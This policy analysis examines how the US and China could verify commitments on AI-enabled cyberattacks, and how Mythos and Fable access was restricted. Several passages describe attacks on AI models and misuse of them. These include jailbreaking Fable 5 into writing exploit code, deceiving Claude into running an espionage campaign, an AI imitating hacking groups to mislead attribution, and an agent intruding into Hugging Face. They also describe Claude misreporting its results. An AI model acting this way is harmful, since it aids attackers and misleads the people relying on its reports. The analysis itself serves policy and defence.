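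*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions about an AI-driven attack: whose system carried it out, who deployed that system, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not answer the others. If an agent on an army server in Arden attacks Belmar's hospitals, Arden's officers may have launched it, or a criminal may have broken into the server and launched it from there. According to the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, the mere fact that an attack came from government networks is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government. Command is even harder to prove. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* considers the question unanswerable for China, because no public record sets out the chain of command for its offensive cyber operations.

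AI weakens some of the older clues about who carried out an attack. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed one AI model to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea while attacking simulated networks. In the ten runs where it took over the network, 55–80% of the techniques it used matched the published record of the group it was imitating. The lead researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools. Matching a group's published habits is also far from enough to fool an investigator who has other evidence, and real groups already share many tools. Still, a government now has a weaker case if it accuses a rival mainly because an attack resembles the rival's earlier work.

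An attack's sophistication has also become a poor clue to whether a government was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

But attackers who use a company's model also create a new set of records. Anthropic could watch a Russian-speaking operator plan and carry out attacks against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It found the evidence consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had already described the same method of theft in July 2026. This supports Anthropic's account of how the attacks worked, but does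 not by itself confirm who was responsible.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An earlier case shows how little outsiders may be able to check. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

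Anthropic had a good view of what Claude did. It estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, approved important steps such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes gave them passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, not any work the attackers did with other tools.

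Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article, pointed out that the company had not named the targets or explained how it identified the hackers. Investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not tell whether they were victims too.

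Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's word, although the authorities it worked with may have seen more. Anthropic has since described the operation more cautiously, calling it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026.

The day after the announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the details (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He called such accusations groundless, said that China opposes hacking, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Fortune (2025) reported that a month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" to attack the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry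 said it had evidence but did not include any in its post.

More evidence would probably not have changed Beijing's answer. In August 2025, American agencies and their foreign partners published an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored spying that included the kind of detailed indicators Murray found lacking in Anthropic's report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dismissed it in similar terms, as politically motivated disinformation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). Published indicators are still useful because a third country can look for them in its own networks and form its own view.

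Even a confession might not have shown that anyone broke a promise. The campaign was espionage, which the proposed pledge against attacking critical infrastructure would not clearly cover. Some of the targets might suggest the commercial theft that Obama and Xi renounced in 2015, but showing a breach of that pledge required proof of motive.

### Why most accusations could be wrong

Suppose 10,000 serious intrusions take place in a year and 1% of them, or 100, breach an agreement. An attribution method correctly flags 90% of the breaches and mistakenly flags 5% of the other intrusions. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 mistaken ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. These numbers are invented, but mistaken flags can outnumber correct ones whenever breaches are a small share of all attacks.

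Cheap AI could make this worse. If criminals used it to raise the total to 100,000 intrusions while governments still committed only 100, the method would make 4,995 false accusations, and fewer than 2% of its accusations would be correct. Its error rate would be the same, but it would apply to far more intrusions that governments did not commit.

A second check would make accusations much more reliable. If investigators rechecked the original 585 flagged cases using another method with the same error rates, they would confirm 81 breaches and about 25 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining accusations would be right. This works only if the two methods fail for different reasons. An AI agent that imitates a foreign group's habits might fool two security companies that both study habits, but it would be less likely to fool an investigator who traced the payments. Investigators can also concentrate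 on attacks for which a government has an obvious motive, since breaches should make up a larger share of those cases.

A single flag would justify asking a question through an incident channel, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions and a much worse one for a counter-attack.

### Putting an incident back together

A promise to report incidents has a different weakness, because outsiders can't tell an unreported incident from no incident. The Paris Peace Forum addressed the evidence problem in July 2026 with two white papers from INTAiC, its new network of AI companies, security firms, researchers and public agencies. The Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that AI developers, network security companies and makers of software that protects individual devices each see a different part of an attack.

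In an attack on a hospital, for instance, the developer may see a customer asking its model to write an exploit, but not know whether anyone used it. The network company may see unusual traffic, and software on the hospital's computers may detect a program encrypting patient files, but it is hard to tell from either whether AI was involved. The three sets of records are in different formats and fall under different laws, and there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related. Governments that promised to report "AI incidents" could therefore disagree in good faith about whether one had happened.

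Developers can hold much of this evidence. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But as the Paris Peace Forum notes, attackers are moving to open-weight models, whose developers see almost nothing of how they are used after release.

INTAiC planned to publish a yearly index of AI misuse, starting in November 2026. It would combine what its partners already publish or choose to contribute, and each partner would keep control of its own data. These terms make it easier for companies to take part. The index could show whether attacks were becoming faster or more harmful, and might give a better idea of how common they are. It could not show that a government had concealed a particular incident, because a partner could leave it out.

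*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link an attack by an AI agent to the AI company's records. When OpenAI's agent intruded into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in its own test. They identified the source only when they connected the two investigations. Under the proposal, an authorised body such as a police force would place a distinctive phrase in material the agent was about to read, then ask the AI company to search its records from those few minutes for the phrase. A match would identify the customer's account, which the company could suspend.

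The method would suit an accident, where everyone wants the agent stopped, but it would be much weaker against a hostile government. Chocron and colleagues assume that the company answers honestly, but its own government might press it to say it found nothing. An account can also belong to a front company or a thief. The method does not cover agents that run entirely on their operator's own computers, including many that use open-weight models.

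### What a test before release can prove

Governments could check fairly easily whether a developer had tested a model at all. Before release, the developer could give an independent body its test results and a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone could later download an open-weight model and compare fingerprints, but an inspector would need access to the company's computers to check a closed one.

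It is much harder to check whether the test was good enough. Breaking into a simulated network proves that a model has the skill, but a capable model may still fail if the testers give it poor tools or stop too early. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), INTAiC's second white paper, warns that measured ability keeps rising as testers use more computing power, so a poorly funded team will underestimate a model. A government that wanted a reassuring result could exploit this by ordering a test that uses little computing power.

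The same white paper discusses who could provide a more independent view, drawing on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries. They described evaluations that other teams could not reproduce, a shortage of people who understood both AI and security, and model access that developers could withdraw. For every $400 that investors put into making AI more capable, philanthropists spend about $1 on research into its safety and security, and almost none of that goes to cyber risks. An American funder said that it takes at least five months to get from a call for proposals to payment. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double within that time.

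The Forum has an interest in stressing the gap it hopes to fill, since both INTAiC papers end by inviting organisations to join the network. Its survey of public funding is still useful because it shows that governments have mostly built testing capacity for themselves. Japan's institute evaluates models but commissions no outside research. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of frontier models' hacking abilities by the National Security Agency, which shares findings at its discretion.

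There is good reason to keep test details secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But secrecy also makes the tests nearly useless for reassuring a foreign government. Government institutes in friendly states could partly solve this problem by running tests together, but American and Chinese officials might have to limit themselves to exchanging descriptions of their methods and a few broad results.

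### Monitoring computing power

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what monitoring chips might involve. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ basic calculations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid a new training run of that size.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the 16 together would pass the threshold for monitoring in about two weeks and reach the banned amount of computation in about four years. A secret project to train a large model would therefore need many more chips, which are harder to hide. Inspectors would look for them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise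 visits, and would at first have continuous physical access to declared chips.

Such monitoring could help check a promise to test new models, because a government that knew of a large training run could ask for the test results. Like a count of chips, the monitoring would reveal little about how people used existing models. The thresholds would also become less meaningful as developers learned to train better models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the inspections might leak sensitive information.

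*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why inspectors would find it hard to prove that a state has no dangerous system. They would need to know what every declared model could do and that no undeclared model existed. Ruling out undeclared models might mean tracking most of a country's large computing centres. Engineers are working on chips that could enforce limits by themselves, but these may take several years to develop.

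### What happens if someone steals the weights

A developer can refuse to give a criminal an account, but that does not help if the criminal has a stolen copy of the model's weights. That copy is as far beyond the developer's control as an open-weight model, and Patell and Guest note that its safeguards can be undone cheaply.

A single theft could defeat a government's promise to restrict access to a model, even if the government had acted in good faith. The developer might not notice the theft for months. If the stolen model later appeared in a third country, a rival might suspect the government of handing it over deliberately, and neither side could easily prove what had happened.

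A promise to restrict a model is therefore no more reliable than the developer's security. An inspector would want to know who can copy the weights and whether the developer would detect it. The same information would help a spy, so American and Chinese companies are unlikely to explain their defences to each other's inspectors. An auditor trusted by both governments could instead report only whether a company had met an agreed standard. That would provide less evidence than a full inspection, but both sides might accept it.

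People can get around restricted access in less complete ways. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks. Companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the same abilities without needing the stronger model's weights. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that American security agencies had accused several Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

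The public evidence that restrictions work is encouraging but comes from the company that imposes them. Anthropic said that none of the cyber operations in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, but it could not have seen anyone using a stolen copy of either model.

### Making restraint believable

When a state can't prove that it is keeping a promise, it may still be able to show that breaking it would be costly. Patell and Guest studied how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a much bigger promise than a cyber pledge, but their reasoning applies to both. They borrow four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations:

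- "Tying hands" means accepting a future penalty for breaking a promise, such as the damage to a leader's reputation after a public pledge.
- A sunk cost is one that the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- Instalment costs work in the same way but continue into the future.
- A reducible cost is one that the state pays now and can recover by keeping its promise.

Patell and Guest have little confidence in sunk and instalment costs, because a government that planned to break its word would accept them too, to buy time. Public pledges are somewhat better, but the penalty for breaking one has to outweigh what the state would gain by cheating, and in cyberspace others also have to discover who cheated.

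Patell and Guest's example of a reducible cost is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in another country. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. The penalty would be serious, but the host would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. With a cyber pledge, its evidence might be as weak as the 15% in the earlier example. Patell and Guest themselves regard the idea as speculative and far outside current policy.

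A state can also offer a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes some actions impossible. One example would be an AI system that lacks dangerous abilities or always refuses to use them, but developers do not yet know how to build a model that refuses reliably. Cybersecurity offers a smaller and more practical version. If an intelligence agency reports a zero-day to the software's maker, the agency's rivals can examine the flaw, install the patch and know that this exploit will no longer work against them. They do not have to trust the agency or identify who carried out an attack, but they still cannot know how many other flaws the agency has kept secret.

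A president may not keep a promise made by a predecessor, so Patell and Guest also suggest changes to domestic law. American presidents must normally inform congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but the law allows exceptions and delays. Congress could tighten these rules for AI-enabled attacks. Foreign governments would not see the secret notices, but they could read the law and would know that more people had a chance to object to an attack.

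Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be. A rival that is unsure of American intentions needs less reassurance than one that already expects an attack.

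## Who gets to use the most capable models?

An organisation that gets a powerful hacking model before attackers do can find and fix the flaws in its own software. Everyone else depends on the company that built the model and on that company's government. In the spring of 2026 the leading developers were American, so a foreign bank or ministry that wanted to check its systems with the best model had to ask an American company for access.

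How much an organisation loses by not having access to the most capable models depends on who wrote its software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Apple had access to Mythos by early June. When Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, customers in Nairobi can install the same update as customers in New York. But Apple's search for flaws does nothing for a payment system that a Kenyan bank wrote itself. That system will be examined with Mythos only if Anthropic gives access to the bank or to a security firm the bank hires.

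### Project Glasswing and similar schemes

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with roughly 50 partners. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included operators of power, water and healthcare systems, and companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, a criterion that favours large organisations in large markets. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

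Anthropic did not name the new partners. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* gives a list of countries that the Financial Times obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The list includes Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, eight countries in continental Europe, and India, Japan and South Korea. It may be incomplete, but it omits China and every country in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

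Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number were 200,000, the enlarged programme would have reached one in a thousand of them.

Other American developers also give selected defenders special access. OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's scheme, describes Anthropic's later verification programme as similar. Google let selected cyber-defence organisations use its Gemini 4 Argon model before the general release, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's rules. Each company sets its own conditions, so a defender that one turns down may still get help from another.

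On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a release. The US government intervened three days after the release.

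### The export order of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos or Fable models. This included its own foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

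The department relied on two legal powers. One lets it place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought both uses were new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export if the underlying technology or source code stayed where it was. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The department had also applied a rule about spies in particular countries to every foreigner.

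Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so after receiving the letter it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on clear technical grounds.

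The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could also write the code demonstrating the exploit.

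Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could repeat the test. The result weakens the case for the order, since an attacker barred from Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model. Officials may have worried more about what else the method might unlock. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks many dangerous abilities, though it expected that someone eventually would.

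The dispute was hard to settle because governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How much does it add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
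4. How easily could other people find it?

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score low on the first question. It might score higher on the fourth, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who worried mainly about how fast a method could spread might therefore want to act, while one who looked at the added danger would not. The two could at least use the four questions to see where they disagreed.

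### What the order meant for allies

The order made no exception for friendly countries. Ten days after Anthropic announced partners in Britain, Japan and elsewhere, the US government barred them all from Mythos 5 on the same terms as a Chinese military laboratory. A foreign hospital or power company that had built its security work around the new models would have lost access immediately.

Objections also came from inside the American market. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis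 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies that foreign employees might reach a controlled model without opening a chat window, because a sales system or programming tool could pass on their requests without anyone noticing.

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The approved group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the filters.

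OpenAI did not receive a similar order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, Wingrove and Metz reported. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. For a foreign customer, such an informal request has much the same effect as an export control, but there is no published rule to challenge in court.

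### What remained restricted after 30 June

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. According to the department's letter, quoted by Baran, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Those commitments included reporting security risks and malicious use, and working with officials on how to release future models. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models before release.

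Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to readmit other partners, including those abroad. Bove's statement that both models were again available to their respective users was therefore not quite true of Mythos 5.

The limit stayed in place in practice through the summer, although the law no longer required it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, according to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic was still coordinating wider access with the American government. In the same month, Anthropic's head of public-sector work spoke of getting all the company's tools to the American government and "our five eye community", FedScoop reported.

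Anthropic widened access on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams to form a programme with three levels. The table combines Park's translation of Anthropic's conditions with a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

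| Level | Who can apply | What they may do | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Respond to incidents, analyse malicious software and do other defensive work | Proof of identity and a security pledge |
| Red Team | Organisations whose main work includes authorised attacks on clients' or their own systems | All of the above, plus penetration testing | Proof of business, login methods that resist phishing, named users |
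| Specialized | A small group that includes major financial institutions, allied governments and testers of safety-critical systems | All of the above, plus high-risk tests on systems such as power grids | Background checks, controls on devices and networks, short-lived login credentials |

Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized level. The US government therefore still helps decide which allied governments get the fullest version, even though it has withdrawn the export order. Existing Glasswing members move into this level.

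By late November Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted organisations on these terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions no restriction to American organisations. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. According to Pogorelec, a company that pays for Claude Enterprise can also use the model without joining the verification programme, through a product that scans the company's code for flaws.

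### The case for restricted access

A restricted release lets the makers of widely used software start fixing flaws before attackers have the same tool. Between April and July, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's own search of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical in severity. Claims Journal reports that the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

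These figures count flaws found, not flaws repaired. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software, acknowledging that Glasswing had not yet lowered the danger enough. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, but many could not use it fully because checking reports and installing patches took too long.

A small, known group of users also makes misuse easier to prevent. The developer can check who they are, limit what each may do and watch for odd behaviour. Anthropic's new conditions give members of the Defense level until 15 December to stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. Criminals in one case in Anthropic's September report had used a stolen key.

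Filters restrict what the general public can do with the most capable models. In Fable, these are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. When they block a question about hacking, an older model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got past them would be less likely to reach anything dangerous. It then tightened them to regain the government's approval. The new filter stopped Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

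### The case for wide access

Security practitioners bear much of the burden of those filters, because Fable blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, which are normal parts of their job. Testers can apply for the Red Team level only as part of an organisation, so those who work alone are limited to defensive work, while criminals can use open-weight models without applying for access. However, Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version.

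Restricting access also harms research. Outsiders found the weakness that led to the June order, and Anthropic now invites them to report other weaknesses. Independent researchers can do less of this work if they may use the model only on the developer's terms. They also have reason to be careful about criticising a company that can withdraw their access.

Supporters of wider access also argue that it would be fairer. Anthropic's test for early access made sense because repairing the most widely used code first protects the most people, but it does little for local software in countries with few large technology firms. Attackers may turn to that local software if well-known products become harder to break into. Konstantinos Komaitis has warned that attackers can use poorly defended countries to reach others, so richer countries would not be safe either.

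Anthropic has tried to reduce the gap without handing out the model. In August it put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October it has also offered open-source projects free regular scans. A scan gives maintainers a list of flaws and suggested repairs but does not let them direct the model, which makes the model harder to misuse. This seems a good compromise for the volunteer who maintains a small image program. It suits a foreign intelligence or defence ministry much less well, because the ministry would have to show its code to an American company.

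More generous admission rules would not solve the problem of dependence. A government with access today could lose it because of a dispute between the developer and Washington in which it has no part. Anthropic and the Defense Department had already fallen out over military uses of AI, and the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. A prudent foreign government would want a second supplier, and might accept a weaker model that it could run on its own computers.

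### How long can restriction last?

On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Moonshot AI had one slightly sooner. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, was released five months after Mythos 5.

Anthropic's vetted users had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by then, so they still had a better tool than the public. Restricting access can preserve such a lead as long as the restricted models keep improving, but it cannot keep any particular skill from the public for long. A five-month lead is too short for a hospital that takes a year to install updates.

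American officials believe that Chinese developers have closed part of the gap by distilling American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an advisory US security agencies issued on 8 September named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China rejected the accusation. Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

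The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better checks on customers could lengthen the American lead if the official is right, but if distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would catch up anyway, though perhaps later.

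Access rules probably make it harder to copy hacking skills directly, because Fable's filters withhold the answers that a rival would most want to train on. The rules do not stop a rival from copying the model's general programming skill, which is also useful for finding software flaws. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict ordinary programming too, and would lose most of its customers.

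China may soon have its own access rules. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would cover installing restricted models on computers abroad, but would not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June, by contrast, treated remote use as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign customer could keep using a model that ran in China but might be unable to get a copy to run at home, and would depend on a Chinese supplier as much as others do on an American one.

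The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. If officials were slow to grant licences, or first demanded safety tests, they could delay new Chinese open-weight models more effectively than any American measure could. Criminals and the defenders whom American companies had turned away could still use the copies they had already downloaded.

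## What can the United States and China agree on?

Access rules let Washington stop an American company from serving Chinese customers and let Beijing delay the export of a Chinese model, but neither government can decide what the other country's developers build or release. If they want to influence that, or even to hear promptly when something has gone wrong, they have to talk. They have held official talks since 2024, with long gaps.

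### From Geneva to Washington

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from agencies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

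In their Brookings proposal for renewed talks, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander say they think the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both delegations for relying on generalists instead of the institutions that know how to test frontier models. Asia Society's account implies that both countries needed to send different people, while MacCarthy and Schonander's implies that mainly China did.

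In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the dialogue's results modest and this statement the most significant of them. The statement was not a formal agreement, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither leader adopted the policy in exchange for the other's promise. The leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

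Talks resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took four months to begin.

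The United States and China discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks, in New York in September. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that China's commerce ministry called the discussion between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, the first dialogue on AI under the trade-talks mechanism. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line and hoped to reach a common view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

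Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results but refers to "artificial intelligence" throughout. The White House maintained that both sides had agreed to use the new term.

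The difference in vocabulary probably matters little for now, because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". It could cause trouble later if an official argued that an accident with an ordinary AI tool was not an "SI incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That would create a second line of communication, and nobody has said publicly which line would carry a warning about a military AI system.

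### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange in November, and each had an agenda for it. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

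The source for the Chinese agenda is Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations told it that time had run short in September and that they planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carried the resulting list. According to the list, the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report an incident.

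The United States and China began the week of the summit at odds over AI. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The same day, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned against "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

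Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate to address AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The report did not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

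Bessent gave the main American account the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not report him mentioning a separate AI session either.

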